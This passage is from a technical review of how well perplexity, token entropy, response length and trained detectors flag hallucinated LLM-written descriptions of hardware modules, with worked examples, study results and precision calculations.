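where F₀(x) is the share of tokens in a reference collection with an entropy of at most x. The reference collection can be a set of answers already judged true. An unsupervised version uses all the answers, without any labels.

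The maximum token entropy helps when an answer contains one very uncertain token among many low-entropy ones. Suppose answer A has 20 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 and a maximum of 0.60, because its sentence allows several wordings. In answer B, 19 tokens have an entropy of 0.10 and the token for a reset value has an entropy of 2.50, so the average is 0.22. Ranking by the average puts A above B. If F₀ is 0.66 at an entropy of 0.22, 0.70 at 0.30, 0.78 at 0.60 and 0.99 at 2.50, the geometric mean of the F₀ values for the average and maximum is √(0.70 × 0.78) = 0.74 for A and √(0.66 × 0.99) = 0.81 for B. Ranking by this score puts B above A.

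Some evidence suggests that average token entropy misses information. Villani and colleagues collected the token entropies of true and false answers separately for each of the 80 combinations. The two distributions still differed in all 80 after they removed the difference in averages. However, with many tokens in each group, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

Token entropy differed only slightly between false and true answers. The median Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.10. A distance of 0.10 could mean, for example, that 30% of the tokens in false answers exceed a certain entropy, compared with 20% of those in true answers. The entropy of an individual token is therefore very weak evidence of whether an answer is true.

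Taking the maximum barely raised the median AUROC, which was 0.652 for perplexity and 0.653 for the new score. The new score was the best of seven simple methods in 43 of the 80 combinations, perplexity in 18 and length in 11. The new score also beat length in 85% of direct comparisons.

The researchers built the reference collection from the same answers they used to measure AUROC. This probably had little effect, since the unsupervised version did just as well, and replacing half of the reference tokens with tokens from false answers changed the median AUROC by only 0.0002. The choice of formula is a bigger concern. They designed the score around patterns in the data and compared 44 variants on the same 80 combinations, so an advantage of 0.001 could easily disappear on new data.

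The maximum is also likely to become less useful in longer texts. If a true text has m independent tokens from the reference distribution, F₀ of its maximum averages about m/(m + 1), which is 0.91 for ten tokens and 0.99 for 100. Nearly every paragraph-length description, true or false, will contain at least one token near the top of the scale. The maximum then contributes almost the same factor to every score, so the ranking again depends mostly on the average.

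### Using the whole sequence of probabilities

A detector that reads the token probabilities in order may bring a larger improvement. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained such a detector, a small neural network with about 5 million parameters. At each position, it receives 20 log-probabilities, covering the chosen token and the leading alternatives, and five derived numbers, such as the entropy of the alternatives and the rank of the chosen token. The network reads the sequence in both directions and classifies the text from the 15% of positions with the strongest internal response, so averaging doesn't hide a short stretch of uncertainty.

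The researchers trained the detector on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarization and writing text from data tables. They tested it on these tasks and six others, including mathematics and code generation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model calculated the probabilities from the finished responses, so the detector doesn't need probabilities from the model that wrote the text.

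On the test set, the network had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 for length alone. Most of the other comparisons use macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives true and false responses equal weight. These are the overall results:

| Input to the detector | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Summary statistics for each response | 0.430 |
| Full sequence, one log-probability per position | 0.593 |
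| Full sequence, five per position | 0.635 |
| Full sequence, 20 per position | 0.670 |

The order of the tokens seems to matter more than the alternative tokens at each position. Replacing summary statistics with a sequence of one log-probability per position raised the score by 0.163, and adding the log-probabilities of the 19 alternatives raised it by another 0.077. This is encouraging for teams whose provider returns only the chosen token's probability.

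The gap between summary statistics and sequences may overstate the weakness of perplexity. Guessing at random would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5 on a balanced set, so the summary-based detector's 0.430 suggests that its cut-off didn't suit many of the tasks. Shapiro and colleagues used a single cut-off for all ten task types, although the share of hallucinations varied widely between them. A signal can rank responses fairly well within one task and still do badly under a shared cut-off, which a team ranking its own batch doesn't need.

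Unlike perplexity, the network also needs training data. It worked on tasks outside its training set, but the researchers used validation data from every type of task to choose settings and the cut-off. They also trained a separate detector for each model that supplied probabilities. Sorting a single batch of 5,000 descriptions by perplexity is much simpler, and a team would have to check whether the detector finds enough additional errors to justify the extra work.

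### Why the studies disagree about length

*The Illusion of Progress* describes response length as a powerful signal, with average AUROCs between 0.643 and 0.693. Villani and colleagues found a median of 0.562, and Shapiro and colleagues found 0.56. These results most likely differ because length works best when every correct answer should be very short.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correct answer was usually a name, a date or a short phrase, and the prompt asked for brevity, so a long response indicated that something had gone wrong. The other two studies included tasks in which length depends on the question. A mathematics problem with six steps needs a longer solution than one with two, whether or not the solution is correct. Shapiro and colleagues also pooled ten kinds of task, so length partly depended on whether the response was a summary or a chat reply.

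A further experiment in *The Illusion of Progress* supports this explanation. The researchers gave a model the same questions with different instructions about length:

| Instruction | Median length, correct | Median length, incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As briefly as possible | 16 | 46 | 69.7% |
| In a few words | 16 | 43 | 69.8% |
| No instruction about length | 94 | 160 | 63.4% |
| Detailed and comprehensive | 196 | 197 | 60.4% |

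When the prompt asked for detail, correct and incorrect answers had practically the same length. Technical descriptions usually come from such prompts, so this row is the most relevant. However, the middle half of the detailed answers had lengths between about 181 and 213, a suspiciously narrow range. A token limit may have cut many of them off, which would have hidden any real difference in length.

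Accuracy was nine percentage points lower for the longest answers than for the shortest. The paper describes length as a contributing cause of hallucination in its main text, but argues in an appendix that length is only a consequence of other processes. The experiment can't show which explanation is correct, because a detailed answer contains more claims and so has more opportunities for error.

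Difficult or unclear questions can also make answers longer and less accurate. The researchers rewrote 1,000 trivia questions to be vague but still answerable. Accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4%, and the average length of even the correct answers rose from 29 to 48. Adding misleading background text before the questions had almost no effect on accuracy. If part of a batch comes from a vague prompt template, those descriptions may be longer and less accurate, and rewriting the template could work better than flagging them one by one.

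For paragraphs of technical prose, about 0.56 is probably a better starting estimate of raw length's AUROC than about 0.69. Length could do better if it is adjusted for the component's size, or if graders mark a whole description false for a single wrong claim.

### From short answers to paragraphs

Most answers in the experiments by Villani and colleagues were short, with medians between 4 and 15 tokens for the question sets, while a technical description may have 100 or more. Averaging over more tokens should reduce noise, and a simulation in the paper suggests that the benefit is large. The researchers created artificial texts of up to 5,000 tokens by drawing random tokens from the pool of true answers and from the pool of false ones. By 1,000 tokens, their score had error rates below one in 1,000.

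That result depends on every token of a false text coming from the false pool. This may be roughly true of a four-word answer that is entirely wrong. But a false technical description is often correct except for one value or sentence, so most of its tokens resemble those of a true description.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The average token entropy in false answers was higher than in true ones by a median of 0.192 standard deviations. Suppose that k of a false description's m tokens have this shift, that the tokens are independent, and that averages are roughly normal. The AUROC of the average entropy is then

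> Φ( 0.192 × k / √(2m) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Text | Tokens with the shift | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10-token answer, entirely wrong | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100-token description, entirely wrong | 100 | 0.91 |
| 100-token description, one wrong sentence | 15 | 0.58 |
| 100-token description, one wrong phrase | 5 | 0.53 |

The value for the ten-token answer is close to the 0.652 the researchers found. The last two rows are probably too pessimistic. False answers also contain harmless tokens such as "the", which reduce the average shift, so the tokens that carry the error may differ by considerably more than 0.192 standard deviations. Even so, perplexity seems likely to work well on descriptions that are wrong throughout, such as one of a component absent from the model's training data, and poorly on isolated mistakes.

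Scoring each sentence separately should recover some of the lost signal. Under the same assumptions, the scores would separate wrong 15-token sentences from true ones of the same length with an AUROC of 0.70 instead of 0.58. But a batch of 5,000 descriptions might contain 30,000 sentences, and many true ones would score highly by chance. A team could rank descriptions by their highest-scoring sentence, but it would have to compare descriptions with similar numbers of sentences.

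None of this helps when a model is confident about something false. Villani and colleagues point out that no entropy-based test can separate true texts from false ones if both have the same entropy distribution, which can happen when the model learned the error in training.

### Larger models

The experiments mostly used models that are small or old by current standards. The GPT-4.1 family gives some indication of how the signal changes with model size, because all three versions answered the same types of question and the same judge assessed their answers. The median perplexity AUROC over the eight question sets was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.66 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for the full GPT-4.1.

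The evidence that perplexity works less well on better models is thin, though such models may make fewer of the obvious, low-confidence errors it can detect. AUROC was lower for the full model than for nano on five of the eight question sets and higher on the other three, including SQuAD, where it reached 0.76. The full model also made few errors on some sets, so those estimates are imprecise. As a group, the OpenAI models were no harder to check than the open-weight ones, with a median AUROC for the Calibrated Entropy Score of 0.669, compared with 0.642 for the open-weight models.

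More capable models seem to be better at judging their own answers. Villani and colleagues also tested P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, P(True) was close to useless, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62. For GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, and it beat perplexity on seven of the eight question sets. Across the four OpenAI models, it beat perplexity in 23 of 32 comparisons.

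P(True) needs a second request for every description and, like perplexity, access to token probabilities. The extra request costs little compared with several minutes of an engineer's time. A team with a capable model that still returns probabilities could rank a few hundred checked descriptions by each score and use whichever score puts more of the false ones near the top.

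## Why flagged descriptions often turn out to be correct

An engineer checking flagged descriptions will usually find more true ones than false ones, even if the signal works fairly well. Suppose 1,000 descriptions in a batch of 10,000 are false, which is close to the error rate Liu and colleagues found in GPT-4's descriptions of short Verilog modules. The team flags the 500 descriptions with the highest perplexity. Of those, 150 are false and 350 are true.

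| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 8,650 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is 30%, three times the base rate, so a checker finds about three times as many errors in flagged descriptions as in the same number chosen at random. But 350 of the 500 flagged descriptions are correct, and 850 false ones have no flag. The error rate among the unflagged descriptions is 8.9%, only slightly below the 10% rate in the whole batch.

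These counts imply an AUROC of about 0.70 if the scores of true and false descriptions are normally distributed with the same spread. The flags cover 15% of the false descriptions and 3.9% of the true ones, so the two means are 0.73 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is Φ(0.73/√2). Under the same assumption, the AUROC would have to be about 0.81 for half of the 500 flagged descriptions to be false.

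Many of the flagged descriptions are correct because true descriptions outnumber false ones nine to one in this batch. That ratio does not explain why those particular 350 score highly. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the scoring model, and correct text can be unlikely for several reasons.

### Rare terms, part numbers and formulas

Suppose a correct 40-token description names a voltage regulator, and the part number takes up six of the tokens. The other 34 have an average NLL of 0.2. If the parts list is in the prompt, the model copies the number with almost no uncertainty, and the description has a perplexity of about 1.19. If a separate scorer without the parts list gives each of the six tokens a probability of 0.1, the same description has a perplexity of 1.67.

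If the model that wrote the description gave each of the part number's six tokens a probability of 0.1, it had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing that exact number, so it probably made the number up. If a separate model did the scoring, the same probabilities may only mean that the scorer has never seen the part. False flags on part numbers should therefore be much more common with a separate scorer, and giving that scorer the source file should remove many of them.

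*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) uses a similar idea to estimate what a model knows. It assumes, plausibly, that high perplexity on a true statement is a sign that the model lacks the fact.

The same is true of formulas and constants. The polynomial for Ethernet's CRC-32 checksum, 0x04C11DB7, appears in so much public code that a model may well have memorized it. A company's private polynomial is just as long, but no public model has been trained on it.

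Real code contains many spikes of this kind. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) scored 50 methods from open-source Java and Android projects with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They grouped the tokens by role, such as literals, types and variables. In a typical group, the 95th percentile of token perplexity was about 75 times the median. Some of the spikes fell on conditions and loops, where the logic may be hard to follow. Others fell on type names, literals and separators. Rong and colleagues suggest that rare identifiers and awkward tokenizer splits cause some of these.

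Rong and colleagues also tried capping token values at each method's 80th percentile, which cut the ratio from 75 to less than 4. A team could cap its NLLs the same way so that one odd name doesn't get a description flagged, but the cap would lower the NLL of a wrong reset value just as much. Rong and colleagues used the cap only to measure how much the spikes dominate, and don't recommend it as a score.

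### Genuine but unfamiliar Verilog

A collection of code can have a high perplexity because it is new to the model. In *hdl2v*, Hong, Roberts and colleagues (2025) assembled Verilog from several sources to train models that write hardware code. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to measure perplexity on 1,000 random entries from each collection.

| Where the Verilog came from | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity |
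|---|---|---|
| Public Verilog modules | 188 | 1.81 |
| The part of those modules that a tool could convert to C | 196 | 2.15 |
| Translation from VHDL, another hardware language | 784 | 2.34 |
| Compilation from Chisel, a higher-level language | 7,395 | 1.55 |
| Compilation from PyMTL3, a Python-based language | 354 | 1.84 |

The Verilog translated from VHDL had the highest perplexity. Hong and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the VHDL came from a wide range of GitHub projects and its Verilog translation was not in the model's training data. The translated Verilog was also some of their most useful training data. After training on it, a larger Qwen model was about 18% more likely to solve a Verilog problem at least once in ten attempts. Filtering out the collection with the highest perplexity would have removed this useful data.

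The entries compiled from Chisel were by far the longest and had the lowest perplexity. They are very repetitive, with only 4,441 distinct tokens among nearly 129 million. A filter for high perplexity would have flagged these entries last, while a filter for long outputs would have flagged them first.

The second row includes only the modules from the first row that a conversion tool could handle. This selection alone raised the perplexity from 1.81 to 2.15. If one part of a batch of descriptions has a higher perplexity than the rest, the mix of components may be the whole explanation.

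This evidence is about code, and prose descriptions may behave differently. Hong and colleagues also didn't check every translated module against its original, so some could contain translation errors, but nothing in their results suggests that errors caused the high perplexity.

### Several equally good wordings

Every choice between correct alternatives adds to a description's NLL. Suppose a description lists a module's six interrupt sources. If the model assigns equal probability to all 720 possible orders, the order alone adds ln 720, or 6.6, to the total NLL. A wrong value with a probability of 0.01 adds only 4.6. In a 60-token description, the order raises perplexity by about 12%. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to list things in the order of the source file.

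A model can also split probability between two correct ways of writing the same value. Programmers write the CRC-32 polynomial as 0x04C11DB7 or, with its bits in reverse order, as 0xEDB88320. A model trained on both forms may split probability between "0" and "E" for the first digit after "0x", then predict each remaining digit with near certainty.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, describe the same problem in a biography that names three of an actress's films. All three titles are correct, but they could be listed in any order, so the model assigns each one a fairly low probability.

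One of the scores they tested, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to correct for this. A small additional model looks at the ten likeliest tokens at each position and judges whether each one would preserve the meaning or contradict it. The score is the negative log of

> probability of the tokens that preserve the meaning / probability of those that preserve or contradict it

Suppose that after "On reset it", the model gives "loads" a probability of 0.50, "takes" 0.30 and "ignores" 0.05, and the other candidates are unrelated. The ordinary NLL of "loads" is 0.69. Under CCP it is −ln(0.80/0.85), or 0.06, because CCP groups "takes" with "loads" and leaves out the unrelated candidates. CCP can't correct for the order of a list unless the additional model classifies a different first item as equivalent.

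### Unusual formats

Verilog programmers write an eight-bit zero as `8'h00`. "The register resets to 8'h00" means the same as "the register resets to 0", but the first has more tokens, and a scorer trained mostly on prose will assign some of them a low probability. Pin tables, timing diagrams drawn with punctuation, and text in capitals can also increase a description's token count and perplexity.

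Experiments on short pieces of code support this. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared clean code with versions containing small constructs known to confuse programmers. Perplexity differed significantly between the two and peaked at the confusing constructs. The paper predicts that average and maximum perplexity will be less reliable signs of confusion in full functions.

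A later result is consistent with that prediction. Rong and colleagues compared 171 pairs of Java methods from before and after changes that reviewers had requested to make the code easier to understand. The less clear version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. A single unusual expression is therefore unlikely to get a long description flagged, but it could flag a 20-token description or one that consists entirely of a register table.

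### Subjects that need many words

Length produces false flags for a simpler reason. Some subjects have more parts to describe. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) asked each of nine models 1,230 questions about three robot systems built with ROS2, a framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages. The prompt listed all of the system's nodes and connections, and the researchers knew the right answers from running the systems.

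| System | Nodes | Average output tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial example | 2 | 150 | 100% |
| Mobile robot | 8 | 177 | 98.2% |
| Robot arm | 40 | 293 | 96.5% |

The answers about the robot arm were almost twice as long as those about the tutorial example, although the prompt limited every response to 100 words. The providers reported these lengths, which may include hidden reasoning. A single length cut-off for all three systems would have flagged mostly answers about the robot arm, and the great majority of those were correct.

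Length still had some value as a signal here. The longest answers, which were to questions about whether one node could send messages to another, made up 1,188 of the 11,070 answers and contained 297 of the 300 errors. Flagging all of them would have given a recall of 99% and a precision of 25%, nine times the base rate, but three quarters of the flagged answers would still have been correct.

Some of the errors also depended on what counts as a communication path. Nearly all of them involved a system-wide channel that every node publishes to by default. In 58 cases, the model's output identified the channel but included an argument that it didn't count as a path between two particular nodes. Another grader might have accepted that argument, which would have lowered the precision further.

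### Over-prediction in HalluEntity

Yeh and colleagues measured how often high scores fall on correct words. They divided 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, averaging 1.6 words each. GPT-4o labelled the entities from existing fact-checks, and the researchers verified the labels. About 15% of the entities were hallucinated.

The next table gives *HalluEntity*'s results for five scores computed with Llama3-8B. Precision and recall are at the cut-off with the best F1, which combines the two. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the 15% base rate.

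| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Entities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 76% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 29% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 26% |

NLL flagged about 62% of all entities, and 82% of its flags were on correct text. Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores built only on individual token probabilities over-predict hallucination. Choosing the cut-off with the best F1 exaggerates this, since a weak signal often scores highest when it flags nearly everything. But a stricter cut-off wouldn't have helped much. NLL's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly its average precision over all cut-offs, was 0.17, compared with about 0.15 for random flags.

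The two better scores use context. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. Focus counts only keywords such as names and numbers, passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that depend on them, and corrects for rarity. To correct for rarity, it multiplies each candidate's probability by a weight that is larger for rarer words, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a rare technical term has a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 8, and common words, each with a weight of 2, share the remaining 0.9. The term's adjusted probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 1.8), or 0.31, and its NLL falls from 2.3 to 1.2.

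Even with these corrections, 62% of the entities that Focus flagged were correct. Focus also requires the model's full probability distributions and attention weights, so a team can use it only with an open-weight model.

The position of a word in its sentence was another source of false flags. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. But NLL produced more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more errors at the end. An engineer reading a highlighted description can reasonably pay less attention to a high score on a word near the start of a sentence.

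Numbers were wrong 36% of the time, more often than most other words. Checking every number would therefore have had about twice the precision of NLL without requiring any probabilities, but it would have missed the many errors that aren't numbers. These rates probably don't apply to descriptions written with a source file in the prompt, because the biographies came from an older model writing from memory.

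All five scores did poorly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were hallucinated, with an F1 of about 0.2. A technical description with one wrong value resembles those biographies. A larger scoring model made little difference in most cases.

A newer system, *Enoki* (2026), extracts individual facts from a text and verifies each one. On the same dataset, it scored an AUROC of 0.797 and an AUPRC of 0.551. Asking GPT-5.2 directly to find the hallucinations gave a similar AUROC of 0.776, but an AUPRC of only 0.366. Two methods with almost the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how many of their flags are false.

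### Scoring with a model that knows the subject

If a scorer flags correct terms because it doesn't know them, a scorer trained on the subject should flag fewer. Consider the sentence "The FIFO passes Gray-coded pointers between its clock domains", which describes a standard technique for moving data between two parts of a chip. These invented NLLs are for the word "Gray", and for "binary" in a false version of the sentence:

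| Word | General model | Hardware model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray (true) | 5.0 | 0.3 | −4.7 |
| binary (false) | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |

The general model would flag the true sentence before the false one. The hardware model ranks them correctly, and the difference between the two models' scores separates the sentences even more clearly.

*Ask a Local* uses this kind of difference to find hallucinated words, with models that specialize in different languages. In its example, about the last Habsburg king of Spain, the true name, Charles, has a high perplexity, but the Spanish model's value does not stand out from the others. The Spanish model's perplexity is significantly higher for the false name, Philip. An instruction-following model rates how relevant each specialist is to the question. The final score combines the disagreement between the relevant specialists and the rest with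 the average perplexity over all the models.

The method was weak at identifying the words that human annotators had marked as hallucinated in answers in 14 languages. Its performance was measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the amount of text marked by both the method and the annotators divided by the amount marked by either. The average IoU was 0.31, ranging from 0.13 for Mandarin to 0.42 for Italian. Marking every word as hallucinated would have scored about 0.3, and other approaches reach about 0.6. The scores it assigned to the text were still somewhat informative, since their rank correlation with the human annotations was positive in every language, at 0.11 to 0.42. Annotators also disagreed about which words to mark, which limits how high any method can score.

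Specializing a model by language is only loosely similar to specializing it in hardware, so *Ask a Local* doesn't directly test whether a hardware model would help. The paper also lists obscure assertions as something its method does not detect. A hardware model would have been trained on text about Gray-coded pointers, but no public model has been trained on a company's private part numbers, so the scorer needs the source file to check those.

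*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) already uses a specialized scorer, though for a different purpose. It generates several versions of a synthetic medical note and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity under a separate medical model, used to avoid bias from the model that wrote the notes. This selects for fluency, and the most fluent version may not be the most accurate.

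In the ROS2 experiment, Duits and colleagues scored all nine models' responses with GPT-2, which is neither specialized nor recent. Responses from OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average perplexity, 103.6, and 99.3% of its answers were correct. Those from chatgpt-4o had the lowest, 19.6, and 95.9% were correct. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between average perplexity and accuracy was 0.35, so the models with higher perplexity were, if anything, more accurate. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, and we can't tell from the averages whether each model's wrong answers scored higher than its right ones. But a team that pooled these responses and flagged the highest perplexities would have spent much of its time checking answers from o4-mini and o3, two of the more accurate models.

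What counts as unusual also depends on the scorer. When Rong and colleagues scored the same 50 methods with several models, typical tokens had similar values, but the upper tails differed substantially. A team with two suitable scorers could start with the descriptions that both rank highly.

### What people find when they check

Very few published studies seem to have inspected the descriptions that rank highest by perplexity or length. Dataset papers more often check the data as a whole. For *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a collection of time series descriptions, researchers manually compared about 2,900 model-written captions with the underlying numbers and found more than 98.6% correct. When errors are this rare, even a useful signal would normally flag many correct descriptions in a row.

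At least one paper, *Towards Robust Instruction Tuning on Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that the overlong texts it examined were hallucinated. But those texts were rewrites of short instructions, which have little reason to be long, unlike descriptions of large modules.

The most thorough audit of flags comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with passages from the official guidelines and flagged the claims it classified as false, without using perplexity. It raised 606 flags across four methods of retrieving the passages, each run three times, and the researchers audited every flag by hand.

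| Result of the audit | Flags | A similar case in a technical description |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | The reset value contradicts the source file |
| Verifier error | 235 | The value is right, but the checker misread the file |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | The detail is in the datasheet but not in the file |
| Correct for another version of the guideline | 37 | The description fits an earlier revision of the module |

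Only 47% of the flags marked true hallucinations. Many claims received several flags, and the figure falls to 37% when each of the 160 distinct claims is counted once. The 87 claims in the last two rows each had a legitimate source, but the guideline in use did not support them, so a strict test of faithfulness could count them as hallucinations too.

This verifier had access to the relevant guideline, but more than half of its flags were wrong or debatable. Perplexity is computed without comparing the description to a source, so 30% precision on a batch of descriptions would be respectable.

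Of the claims flagged under all four retrieval methods, 56% were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

The audit also shows the danger of treating a flag as proof of an error. The system automatically rewrote the claims it had flagged. The verifier had wrongly rejected 75 distinct claims, and 15 of them became false when rewritten. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers. A team that has a model rewrite every flagged description could make some correct ones false in the same way.

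A practising internist also reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From this review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval: 0.7% to 6.7%). The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so that rate implies about 450 errors, more than the 284 among the flagged claims.

### When every flag is a false alarm

Suppose engineers check 20 of the 500 flagged descriptions in the first example and find all of them correct. If they picked the 20 at random, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among the flagged descriptions is below about 14%. The limit comes from solving

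> (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 13.9%. At any higher error rate, 20 correct descriptions in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. Fifty correct out of 50 would lower the limit to 5.8%, and 100 out of 100 to 3.0%.

The calculation assumes that the engineers notice every error. It also doesn't apply if they started at the top of the list, because the 20 highest-scoring descriptions may not be typical of the other 480. And it gives no direct information about the 9,500 unflagged descriptions.

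The batch may still contain many false descriptions. If the signal works as well as in the example, flagging 15% of false descriptions and 3.9% of true ones, an upper limit of 14% false among the flagged descriptions implies a base rate of up to about 4%, or 400 false descriptions in 10,000. If the signal doesn't work at all, the base rate could be as high as 14%, or 1,400 false descriptions. It could be higher still if false descriptions tend to have low perplexity, as they might when a model repeats a common misconception.

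The other tempting conclusion is that the signal is useless. Whether the evidence supports this depends on the base rate. The table shows the chance that 20 random flags are all correct:

| Base rate | Signal works as in the example | Signal has no value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 34% | 75% |
| 4% | 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 12% |

At a base rate of 1.4%, the highest that fits the *CaTS-Bench* check, a useful signal would still flag 20 correct descriptions about a third of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against the signal. At 10%, the same result would be about 150 times as likely with a useless signal as with a working one. A team that knows its base rate is around 10% has good reason to stop relying on perplexity for that batch. A team that doesn't know its base rate can't tell which conclusion applies without also checking a random sample of unflagged descriptions.

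The review should also look at what the 20 flagged descriptions have in common. If 18 of them are register tables, the engineers have mostly learned that register tables get high scores, and perplexity might still be useful for ranking the ordinary prose.

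## False descriptions that neither signal catches

In the batch of 10,000 descriptions above, neither signal flagged 850 of the 1,000 false ones. Some were missed because one wrong token hardly changes the perplexity of a long text. Others would be missed at any length because the model gave the wrong token a high probability. These errors are as fluent as correct text, don't make the text longer, and can have a lower perplexity than a correct description.

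Suppose a model describes a serial port. The port's source file takes its parity setting, which controls a simple error check, from a constant in another file. The constant selects even parity, but most serial ports use none, so the model writes "It sends eight data bits, no parity and one stop bit." These are invented probabilities for the word before "parity", in a 40-token description whose other tokens have an average NLL of 0.2:

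| Version | Probability of the word | NLL | Perplexity of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no parity" (false) | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| "even parity" (true) | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.32 |

An engineer working down a list sorted by perplexity would reach the true version before the false one. Both versions have 40 tokens, so length doesn't distinguish them.

Besides plausible defaults, a model can repeat false statements from its training data. For example, many programmers wrongly believe that declaring a variable `volatile` in C makes it safe to share between threads. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that uses entropy to decide whether to look up an answer. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, but there was some overlap, which the paper attributes to misconceptions learned in training. These have low entropy, so the system skips the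 lookup. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), wrong answers to questions about citations tended to have lower entropy than right ones. The paper recommends checking citations by external lookup, which also makes sense for the standards and clause numbers in a technical description.

### How often models are confidently wrong

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. For each of seven models, they kept the trivia and search questions that the model consistently got right, then asked them again after a short opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The models now got some of them wrong. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.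 Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its wrong answers. About 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion one, or slightly more so.

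These percentages may not apply to a batch of descriptions, because the researchers chose openings that tend to provoke errors and excluded questions on which a model had learned the wrong answer. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar range of 9% to 43% for confident errors made when the model knows the answer. It also describes "uninformed guesses", in which a model doesn't know the answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

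*RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that looks like such a guess. Asked who owns Perplexity, the AI search company, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "Jascha Stoever" with high token probabilities. The perplexity measure had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.78 for this model on four question sets. A signal can therefore do fairly well on average and still miss a completely false name.

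Confident errors may become a larger share of all errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that models increasingly state when they don't know something, so the remaining errors are mostly confident ones. If a model declines to describe an unfamiliar module, the batch loses a description that perplexity might have flagged.

### False sentences in book summaries

False text can lower perplexity. For *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, GPT-4o altered about half of some 7,500 expert-written summaries of book chapters. It either added a made-up sentence or rewrote an existing sentence to contradict the original. Mean perplexity, computed with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 18.52 to 18.26. The paper treats the fall as evidence that the altered summaries were still fluent.

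A small difference in style could explain the drop in perplexity. For a summary of average length, 505 tokens, the drop corresponds to a total NLL about 7 lower. If the change came from replacing one 25-token sentence, the new sentence's average NLL per token only had to be about 0.3 lower than the old one's. A sentence by GPT-4o could easily be that much more predictable than one by a human expert. Length would be little help, because adding a 25-token sentence lengthens the summary by only 5%, and rewriting a sentence may not lengthen it at all.

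The experiment differs from a normal batch of descriptions, in which one model writes both the true and the false sentences. The paper also reports only the two means, which don't show how well perplexity ranked individual summaries. But the errors were hard to find by other methods too. GPT-4o-mini, given both the chapter and the summary, had a balanced accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained for the task reached 67%.

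### Perplexity and factual accuracy on science topics

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity directly with factual accuracy. They trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-J then wrote short articles from titles alone, including 231 on science topics such as follicular drug delivery. Another model split each text into claims and checked them against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims that the real article supported.

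The researchers found no correlation between perplexity and FactScore on the science topics. Many texts with low perplexity had low FactScores, and many with high perplexity had high FactScores. The researchers trained other versions with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect individual examples. One of these often had a lower average perplexity on a topic than the ordinary version, but its average FactScore was lower, at 53.6% compared with 56.1%.

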